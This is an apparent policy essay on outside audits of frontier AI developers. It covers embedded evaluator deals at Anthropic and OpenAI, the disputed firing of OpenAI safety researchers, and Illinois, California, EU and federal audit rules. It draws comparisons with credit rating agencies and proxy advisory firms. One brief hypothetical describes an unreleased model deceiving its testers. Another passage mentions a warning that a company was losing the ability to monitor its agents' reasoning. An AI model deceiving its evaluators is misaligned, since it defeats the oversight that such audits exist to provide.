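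UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. In the lowest tier, SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and don't need permission to publish. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

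Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but a bank can't choose whether to have inspectors or who employs them. Anthropic invited METR, and no law requires the company to keep METR there.

OpenAI followed a month later with its agreements with four outside assessors. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) and in the assessors' own announcements differ a good deal from Anthropic's:

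| Evaluator and host | Team and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's risk teams; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No prior approval; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
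| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought, and selected internal evaluations | Results on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the evaluator's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and it will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted version of its report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

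Transluce's report will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of the work. This is a small example of evaluators' own standard becoming part of an agreement with a frontier developer, though Transluce, not OpenAI, has to meet it.

The limit on internal models could matter a lot. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers far more often than any released one, it would be allowed to tell the board committee but not the public. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but some of the main risks of AI agents arise while companies use them internally.

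Apollo's staff face a different restriction. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which would tell readers that something is missing but not what. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the deal.

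METR sets its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the one training run it is to study. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) METR has very different access at two competing companies in the same autumn, which suggests that an evaluator's access depends more on what the company will allow than on the evaluator's method.

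Unlike the other three, Goodfire has OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting. He considers all four good choices and welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. He thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House accord but fall short of what Altman promised.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

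OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These points are fair, but OpenAI could have matched Anthropic's agreement with METR, which was already a month old.

More time inside a company would help evaluators. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI, or at most 18 working days in total. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's six people will have around 500 working days.

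A long stay could also make evaluators less independent. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to the Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every few months might reduce the problem, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works, and there are very few people to rotate.

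### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled.

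The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

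The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had contracted for the investigation. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had set their messages with him on the app Signal to disappear. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice.

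All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the newspaper that the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is right. A company may dismiss people who leak its designs, or use a leak inquiry to get rid of critics. Either could affect evaluators in much the same way. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and an evaluator can't easily measure how much they have stopped telling her.

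Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and the November agreements contain some. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This protects confidential designs and gives employees a clear procedure, but it also means that these employees can't tell Apollo about a problem their managers would rather keep quiet without the company knowing.

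## How law gives force to criteria it did not write

OpenAI could largely decide what Apollo and Transluce saw of its models, because no law gave either organization a right to see anything. This will change somewhat in 2028, when an Illinois law starts requiring the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But the legislators left others to write most of the auditor's criteria.

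If a law requires companies to meet a private criterion, a company that departs from it breaks the law, even when nobody gets hurt. The criterion is then a legal rule rather than a de facto standard, even if a private body still writes the text. A law can also give a criterion weight without requiring it. A company may then depart from the criterion but will find it harder to satisfy a regulator or win a lawsuit.

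### Five legal routes

Legislators give private criteria legal force most directly through incorporation by reference, naming a private document and ordering people to follow it. Most American states do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes. Legislators keep control of the content if the law names one edition, but if it adopts whichever edition is current, the association can change what the law requires by revising its code.

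Under a presumption of conformity, a company that follows a named standard counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. Such a presumption is planned for the CEN and CENELEC standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not be enough to qualify for it because, as CEPA points out, the two standards are not interchangeable.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets a criterion. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO 27000 standards. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the audit law, would treat some AI developers as having complied if they agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice.

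Private criteria can also affect the standard of care in negligence. When someone sues over an injury, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a case about a collapsed ladder, the court can consider the ladder industry's own safety code, even if no statute mentions it.

Finally, a law can require an audit without specifying the criteria. American securities laws of the 1930s required companies to have independent accountants check their accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then let the accounting profession write most of the accounting rules.

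### Illinois requires audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows.

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

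The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this rule would exclude a firm like Faculty, whose owner promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. The auditor also needs "demonstrated competence", but no state body licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice, so Larkspur, the imaginary developer, could interview five firms and hire the one that asked for the fewest access logs.

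The criteria come from three places. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and risks from models used inside the company. The developer then decides what to promise on each topic. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which has a settled meaning for financial accounts but not yet for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to build.

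The first few firms to do Illinois audits may therefore decide what the phrase means. They could adopt either AEF-1, which is the evaluators' own list of minimum conditions, or Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels. They could also draw on ISO/IEC 42001, because one of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates international standards.

Suppose Larkspur's framework promises that only forty employees can access its model weights, and the auditor finds that sixty can. Her report must describe any material deviation from the framework. Larkspur has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that, so bad publicity may matter more.

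If the framework had promised only "appropriate restrictions" on access, she would have much less to report. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises. It limits this a little by requiring the framework to be public, so raters such as SaferAI can mark it down.

A favourable report shows that Larkspur has had its audit, but it doesn't protect the company from a lawsuit over a violation the auditor missed.

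### California regulates the auditors

Two California bills became law on 9 September 2026. Neither obliges a developer to have an audit.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider existing standards, including those from auditors and AI companies, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Büthe and Mattli would expect those engineers to have considerable influence, since they know best which requirements their employers already meet. Applicants for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods.

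The most important change to SB 813 before it passed weakened the legal protection a company would get from an audit. An early draft made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft replaced the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the enacted version, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

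In an example with invented numbers, Larkspur faces a $200 million claim and has a 30% chance of losing, so its expected loss is $60 million. A complete defence would save it all $60 million, and a presumption that halved its chance of losing would save $30 million. If the audit were just one more piece of evidence and lowered the chance to 25%, it would save $10 million. Larkspur would pay $12 million for a thorough audit under either draft, but under the enacted law it would do so only if it had other reasons to want one.

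The weaker version also does less damage if the auditors are careless, because under the first draft someone injured by a badly certified model might have had no claim against its developer.

Under AB 1405, from January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes an audit of whether Anthropic follows its published framework, because California already requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. A METR test of whether a model can hack a server would probably fall outside the definition.

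According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not audit their own work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had an important role at the company in the subject being audited during the previous 12 months. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. The state therefore expects private bodies to write most of the technical content, much as Illinois does.

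Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants satisfy the law's rules on independence and reporting if they comply with professional standards, including those of the AICPA, and their reports cover the required subjects. This comes close to incorporation by reference, although other auditors don't have to follow the AICPA's rules. The law doesn't specify an edition, so the AICPA may be able to change what California accepts by revising its code. The AICPA also has a joint offering with AIUC, so it helps sell AI audits and also writes rules for the accountants who perform them.

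*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls California's SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. Illinois had made such assessments compulsory two months earlier, but California was the first of the two to say who is fit to do them. Virginia may go further, having told a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects Virginia legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

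### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require audits. As amended, it relies mainly on developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together form "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate the same models across the country. "De facto" has a different sense here, since the criteria are public law within each state. But the argument is good, and it applies to audits even though only Illinois requires them. Larkspur has no separate model for Illinois, so its Illinois audit would also inform customers in Texas.

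The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test their models that pose systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company is exempt if its model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for example after a public call open for 20 business days.

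The AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them but lets them do it internally. Experts appointed by the European AI Office led the drafting of the code, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for formal European standards.

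| Law or code | Who chooses the auditor | Who writes the criteria | What a favourable report gains the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, every year from 2028 | The state lists topics, the developer makes the promises, and auditors' standards fill the gaps | It has met the duty to be audited, but gets no immunity |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | A state agency identifies standards, and the auditor proposes methods | Evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
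| California AB 1405 | The company, from a state register from 2029 | Industry bodies, including the AICPA for accountants | A signed report, with no legal protection |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Mostly the developer, within the state's requirements | Nothing specified |
| EU code of practice | The company that signed | Experts convened by the AI Office, with evaluators choosing the tests | Help in showing compliance with the AI Act |

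### What Congress might change

No federal law requires AI audits so far. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI legislation.

The closest attempt is a June 2026 discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under the draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), federally licensed verification organisations would carry out the audits. *A view from DC* (IAPP) calls this a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea. The draft's main provisions on frontier models would expire after three years, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026).

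On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on third-party audits. Depending on how courts read "new", this might have cancelled the Illinois duty before the first audit. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. The full revised text was not yet public.

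Obernolte hopes the House will pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the bill fails, someone will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

A rival bill would rely much less on private auditors. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, and the agency would normally have 30 days to review them. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about the clearances, at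 least for tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons.

A federal audit law could change what Illinois requires. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, if those rules also require independent audits. If Congress adopted a private auditing standard, that standard could therefore become part of Illinois law without another vote in Illinois.

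### Could audit criteria decide negligence cases?

Developers may have a reason to meet private criteria even where no statute mentions audits. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people.
2. To decide what care was reasonable, courts look at what is customary in the industry.
3. Audit criteria and reports record what is customary.
4. Developers change their conduct to avoid losing lawsuits.

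If all four are true, the people who write audit criteria influence who pays for AI accidents, and developers will follow those criteria to avoid paying.

The first premise is fairly secure when a model injures its own user. It is less certain when a criminal uses the model to hurt a stranger, because courts sometimes hold that a later crime breaks the causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. The second premise is well established. A defendant that skipped a precaution its competitors take will usually have trouble justifying the omission.

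The third premise is the weakest. Many criteria describe what their authors wish companies did. The median developer scored 18% on SaferAI's criteria, so a plaintiff could hardly present them as industry custom. She would do better to cite practices most developers share, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release. The White House accord, in which six developers promised to have outside auditors, could also help her. American courts often admit private safety codes as evidence of what was feasible, even when many companies ignored them.

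The fourth premise depends on how likely lawsuits are and how much they cost. There have been too few judgments against AI developers to tell.

A developer that follows industry custom can still lose in court. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would probably have sent them into harbour. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must decide what care requires.

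If every frontier developer gave outside testers only four days with a new model, a court could still find that four days was too short, so a developer could not win simply by showing that it had passed the same audit as everyone else. Failing a common criterion therefore hurts a defendant more than meeting it helps. This puts pressure on companies below the industry norm, but gives the others less reason to exceed it than a strict court could.

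Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. American courts have traditionally let doctors defend themselves by showing that they followed their profession's customary practice. If AI developers persuaded courts to treat them the same way, meeting audit criteria that recorded the industry's custom could become an almost complete defence. A good argument against this is that AI developers lack the licences and long tradition of professional discipline that doctors have.

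The Illinois audits will give plaintiffs new evidence. SB 315 doesn't let injured people sue for violations of the Act itself, but it preserves their rights under other laws. If an audit report shows that Larkspur broke its own rule on access to weights, someone harmed after a thief stole those weights could use the report in a negligence case. Larkspur must also keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a court could order the company to hand it over. A company that expects this may press its auditor to describe problems mildly.

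### The credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when law relies on private judgments for decades. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and similar firms grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay.

In 1975 the SEC began to use credit ratings in its rules on how much capital stockbrokers must hold. In calculating its capital, a broker could count more of a bond's value if "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated the bond highly. Under a later version of the rule, a broker with $100 million of long-term corporate bonds had to deduct about $9 million if the bonds had good ratings and about $15 million if they did not. The SEC later used ratings in its rules for money market funds too, and other regulators used them in rules for banks and insurers.

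The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that these rules had given the agencies a "regulatory licence". In his view, companies paid for ratings largely because a good one brought legal advantages, whether or not it gave investors new information. He pointed out that ratings often lagged behind market prices and that the agencies prospered anyway. The usual reply was that agencies had sold ratings for decades before 1975, so investors must have found them useful.

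A 2010 study by Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan provides strong evidence that the law gave credit ratings part of their value. They studied DBRS, a Canadian agency that had been rating American companies for years when the SEC recognised it in 2003. Recognition changed the legal use of its ratings but added no information about the companies. Afterwards, companies' borrowing costs moved in the direction of their DBRS ratings. A DBRS rating one notch better than those of the other agencies lowered a company's cost of debt by about 0.39 percentage points, or nearly $2 million a year on a $500 million bond.

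After the 2008 financial crisis, in which many highly rated mortgage securities failed, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and find other measures of creditworthiness. The agencies took much longer than Congress had intended. The SEC changed its capital rule for brokers in 2013 and was still removing a reference from another rule in 2023.

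The three largest agencies still issue about 95% of outstanding ratings, by the SEC staff's count. Pension funds and bond indexes kept using ratings in their own rules, and so did state insurance regulators, whom the order didn't cover. In 2017 Partnoy himself wrote that ratings remained influential and that the agencies were still not accountable for them. Perhaps he had overestimated the licence's importance and investors simply like ratings, or perhaps 35 years of legal reliance had created habits that survived the change in the law. The removal was too slow and incomplete to show which explanation is right.

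AI law doesn't yet give auditors this much power. No American state grants a benefit for receiving a particular grade, and California requires a public notice stating that registering an auditor is not an endorsement. But a federal law that let only a few licensed organisations do compulsory audits would create something closer to Partnoy's licence.

Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue the agencies over ratings quoted in the documents for a bond sale. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required issuers to include them when selling bonds backed by assets such as car loans, so sales of these bonds stalled. The day after the Act became law, SEC staff told Ford's lending company that it could leave the ratings out, and they later extended the exemption indefinitely. Illinois could face a similar choice between enforcing and waiving its requirement in 2028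 if the few qualified auditors refused to work on the state's terms. The EU's code excuses a developer that can't find an evaluator, but SB 315 contains no such exception.

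## Proxy advisory firms: how they came to shape corporate governance

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis sell nearly all proxy advice in the United States. SEC rules gave credit ratings a legal use for decades, but no American law has ever required an investor to take advice from a proxy advisory firm. A board may still rewrite its chief executive's pay package because it expects one of these firms to object. Economists have studied the firms' influence for more than fifteen years.

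### From guideline to vote

Shareholders can vote at a company's annual meeting without attending it, by authorising someone else (a proxy) to cast their votes. A large investment fund may have to do this for thousands of companies, most of which meet in spring. Companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly the whole American stock market by value, put more than 25,000 items to a vote each year.

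Before updating their guidelines each year, ISS and Glass Lewis ask investors and companies for their views. The firms' analysts then apply the guidelines to each company's ballot and send clients a report that recommends a vote on every item.

One example is the shareholder vote on top executives' pay, often called "say on pay", which most listed American companies have had to hold at least once every three years since 2011. The vote is advisory, so the board can legally ignore the result. Suppose that Calder Pumps, an imaginary manufacturer, paid its chief executive $14 million last year although its shares have done worse than its competitors' for several years.

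ISS starts by comparing the chief executive's pay with the company's performance. Since February 2026 it has made this comparison over five years instead of three, according to Haynes Boone's *Key ISS and Glass Lewis Updates for 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Calder does badly in the comparison, so an analyst reads the board's explanation, finds it unconvincing and recommends a vote against the pay plan.

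ISS's clients can use that recommendation in different ways. One fund's staff read the report, disagree with it and vote for the plan. Another fund has a custom policy of opposing any package above $10 million, which ISS applies for it. A pension manager with a small staff has told ISS to vote its shares as ISS recommends. For such clients, Paul Washington explained in *Testimony in House Hearing*, the firm fills in and submits an electronic ballot without the client having to look at it first. Washington runs the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and lawyers, so he speaks for the companies that proxy advisory firms judge.

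Calder's pay plan passes with 65% of the vote. If a plan gets less than 70%, ISS may recommend voting against the directors on the pay committee at the next annual meeting, unless it considers the board's response adequate. Glass Lewis may do the same if a plan gets less than 80%. The directors on Calder's pay committee therefore have a personal reason to change the plan, even though it passed.

ISS may also have caused the low vote that it then asks the board to respond to. The best available estimate is that its opposition lowers support for a plan by 25 percentage points, so a plan that would have got 90% would get 65%.

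### How ISS and Glass Lewis grew

ISS opened in 1985 and Glass Lewis in 2003. Their basic advantage is that analysing a ballot costs about the same whether one investor or a thousand use the analysis. If the work hypothetically cost $3,000 per company, an investor with shares in 3,000 companies would spend $9 million a year to do it alone, while a thousand investors sharing the cost would pay $9,000 each.

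Most investors also have little reason to spend more. If a fund owns 0.1% of Calder and careful voting makes Calder worth $10 million more, the fund's clients gain $10,000. The other shareholders, who include the fund's competitors, get the rest without paying for it.

Regulation also increased demand for proxy advice. In 1988 the Labor Department told managers of company pension plans that voting was part of their duty to the plans' members. In 2003 the SEC adopted a rule for investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* summarises the rule as requiring an adviser that votes on a client's behalf to adopt procedures "reasonably designed" to ensure that it votes in the client's best interest. Mutual funds also had to start publishing their votes every year.

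The rule didn't require investment advisers to vote every share or to buy recommendations. But a fund that had to publish thousands of votes needed a reason for each one, and following an independent proxy adviser's recommendation was cheap and easy to defend.

SEC staff strengthened that reason in 2004. Suppose an asset manager runs Calder's pension plan and also votes on the pay of Calder's executives. The manager might vote for the pay to keep the pension business. In letters to ISS and to Egan-Jones, a smaller proxy advisory firm, the staff indicated that a manager could deal with such a conflict by following an independent firm's recommendations. The manager could usually satisfy itself that the firm was independent by reviewing the firm's procedures for handling conflicts, without checking for a conflict at every company.

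The staff withdrew both letters in September 2018. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, acknowledged that the SEC's past actions may have led advisers to view the firms' services as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor". He was speaking for himself, but his position makes this close to an official admission.

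Regulation can't be the whole explanation, since ISS had been in business for 18 years before the 2003 rule, and the two firms have kept thousands of clients since the staff withdrew the letters. The business probably began because shared research was cheap, and the rules then gave cautious compliance officers a reason to rely on that research more.

### Who owns the firms

The shareholders who use proxy advice neither own nor govern the firms that sell it. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse owns ISS, and the Canadian private equity firm Peloton Capital Management owns Glass Lewis, as Lux, Choe and Terry report in *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (2026). ISS has more than 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300.

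The assumption used to be closer to the truth for Glass Lewis. Two large Canadian investors, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the Alberta Investment Management Corporation, owned the firm until March 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *Glass Lewis*. An ISS client may own shares in Deutsche Börse, a listed German stock exchange, but a small stake gives it no say over ISS's guidelines.

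Investors have power over the firms as clients, because they can cancel their contracts, answer the annual surveys, or pay for a policy of their own. ISS ran about 480 custom policies in 2025. For 2026, ISS ended its general support for shareholder proposals on climate, diversity, political contributions and human rights, and now judges each one separately. It attributed the change to client feedback, according to EIN Presswire's *Key Considerations for the 2026 Proxy Season*. Republican officials had been attacking ISS over the same proposals for years, so client feedback may not be the only reason.

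Investors also have power as voters, because a recommendation has no effect unless they follow it when they vote. If ISS opposed every pay package above $1 million, most clients would probably ignore that advice long before they cancelled the service.

### How much do recommendations change votes?

James Copland, David Larcker and Brian Tayan examined the votes of 713 institutional investors in 2018. These investors voted 95.3% of their shares for pay plans that ISS supported, compared with 67.6% for plans it opposed. The gap has not obviously narrowed since. Washington reports that pay plans at S&P 500 companies in the year to June 2024 averaged 92.8% of the vote with the two firms' support and 58.0% without it.

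These gaps don't show that the recommendations changed anyone's vote. If Calder's pay plan is outrageous, both ISS and the investors will notice, and many investors would vote against it whatever ISS recommended.

Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen got around this problem in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016) by using a regression discontinuity design. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at a company's pay if its shareholder returns over one year and over three years were both below the median for its industry. A company just below the cutoff is almost identical to one just above it, but is more likely to get a negative recommendation. If it also gets fewer votes, the recommendation is the likely cause.

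The calculation is a simple division:

effect of a negative recommendation = (drop in support at the cutoff) / (rise in the chance of a negative recommendation at the cutoff).

If crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a negative recommendation by 16 percentage points and lowered average support by 4 points, a negative recommendation would reduce support by 4 / 0.16 = 25 points. The 16 and 4 are invented, but Malenko and Shen's actual estimate was also 25 points.

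This is the strongest evidence that ISS influences votes, because investors would have little other reason to react to that cutoff. But the estimate comes from the first years of pay votes and applies to companies near the cutoff whose recommendation depended on the closer look. ISS's opposition might have much less effect on the vote when a plan is so bad that every investor can see it.

Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick compared institutions with individual shareholders, who mostly don't see ISS's reports. When ISS opposed management, support fell by 50.7 points among institutions but only 1.8 points among individuals. Lux and colleagues treat individuals as a natural control group and conclude that the recommendations themselves drive institutional votes. That inference would be weaker if many individuals back management out of loyalty, since they would then vote for a bad pay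 plan even when ISS was right to oppose it. Individuals voted only 28% of their shares in 2025, according to Mondaq's *SEC Gives The Greenlight To Retail Investor Voting Programs*, and those who vote may be unusual.

Other researchers have looked for investors who follow recommendations automatically. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that more than a quarter of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Paul Rose identified 114 institutions, with $5 trillion under management, whose votes in 2020 matched ISS's or Glass Lewis's recommendations at least 99.5% of the time.

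Rose's threshold is less strict than it sounds, because nearly everyone agrees on about 95% of ballot items. If an institution matches every recommendation on those, its overall rate reaches 99.5% when

0.95 + 0.05*x* = 0.995,

which gives *x* = 0.9. It could therefore reject one in ten recommendations on contested items and still count as an automatic follower. Most of the 114 probably do follow closely, but the figure alone doesn't prove that nobody was reading the reports.

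### Evidence for a smaller effect

*The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), by Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan, estimates that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of the votes when a director stands unopposed. The estimate adjusts for facts about the company and the director that investors care about anyway. For example, both ISS and shareholders object to a director who skips a third of board meetings. Copland, Larcker and Tayan's unadjusted gap for unopposed elections was about 18 points.

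The two estimates may both be right. Anyone can check whether a director attended meetings, but judging a pay package with three kinds of share award takes more work, so investors have more reason to rely on an analyst. A shift of 10 points also matters in a close vote, and nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals in the seasons before 2019 passed or failed by a margin of 10% or less.

The largest investors follow proxy advisory firms least. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Barbara Novick, a co-founder of BlackRock, pointed out that ISS supported more than 70% of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 seasons, while four of the largest asset managers supported between 14% and 33%. BlackRock wants to be seen as voting independently, but outside research supports her point. Davidson Heath and colleagues found that when ISS and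 management disagreed, index funds sided with management 55.5% of the time, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street did so even more often.

Lux and colleagues argue that if ISS's advice were obviously correct, these well-resourced investors would agree with it, so smaller investors must be deferring to ISS because they can't do the analysis themselves. That is plausible, but the large investors may just be friendlier to management. If so, their votes reflect their own preferences and are little evidence of whether smaller investors are deferring.

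### Companies that change before the vote

ISS can influence a company even if shareholders never vote against it. After ISS recommended voting against General Electric's pay plan, the company added performance conditions in April 2011 to share options it had already granted to its chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt. ISS then changed its recommendation.

*Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015), by David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal, examines a large sample of companies around the first compulsory pay votes. It reports that a significant number changed their pay programmes before the vote, in directions the proxy advisory firms were known to favour. Such changes make a private criterion a de facto standard. They also lead studies of votes to understate the firms' influence, because a company that complies in advance gets a favourable recommendation and a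 high vote, neither of which reveals that it changed its programme.

Share prices fell slightly when companies announced these changes. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal conclude that the advisory firms' policies led boards to make decisions that cost shareholders money. Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and David Oesch looked at companies that changed their pay plans after a poor vote and found that their share prices did not react (*Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, 2013). So there is decent evidence that the advisory firms change how companies pay executives, but little evidence that the changes make shareholders better off.

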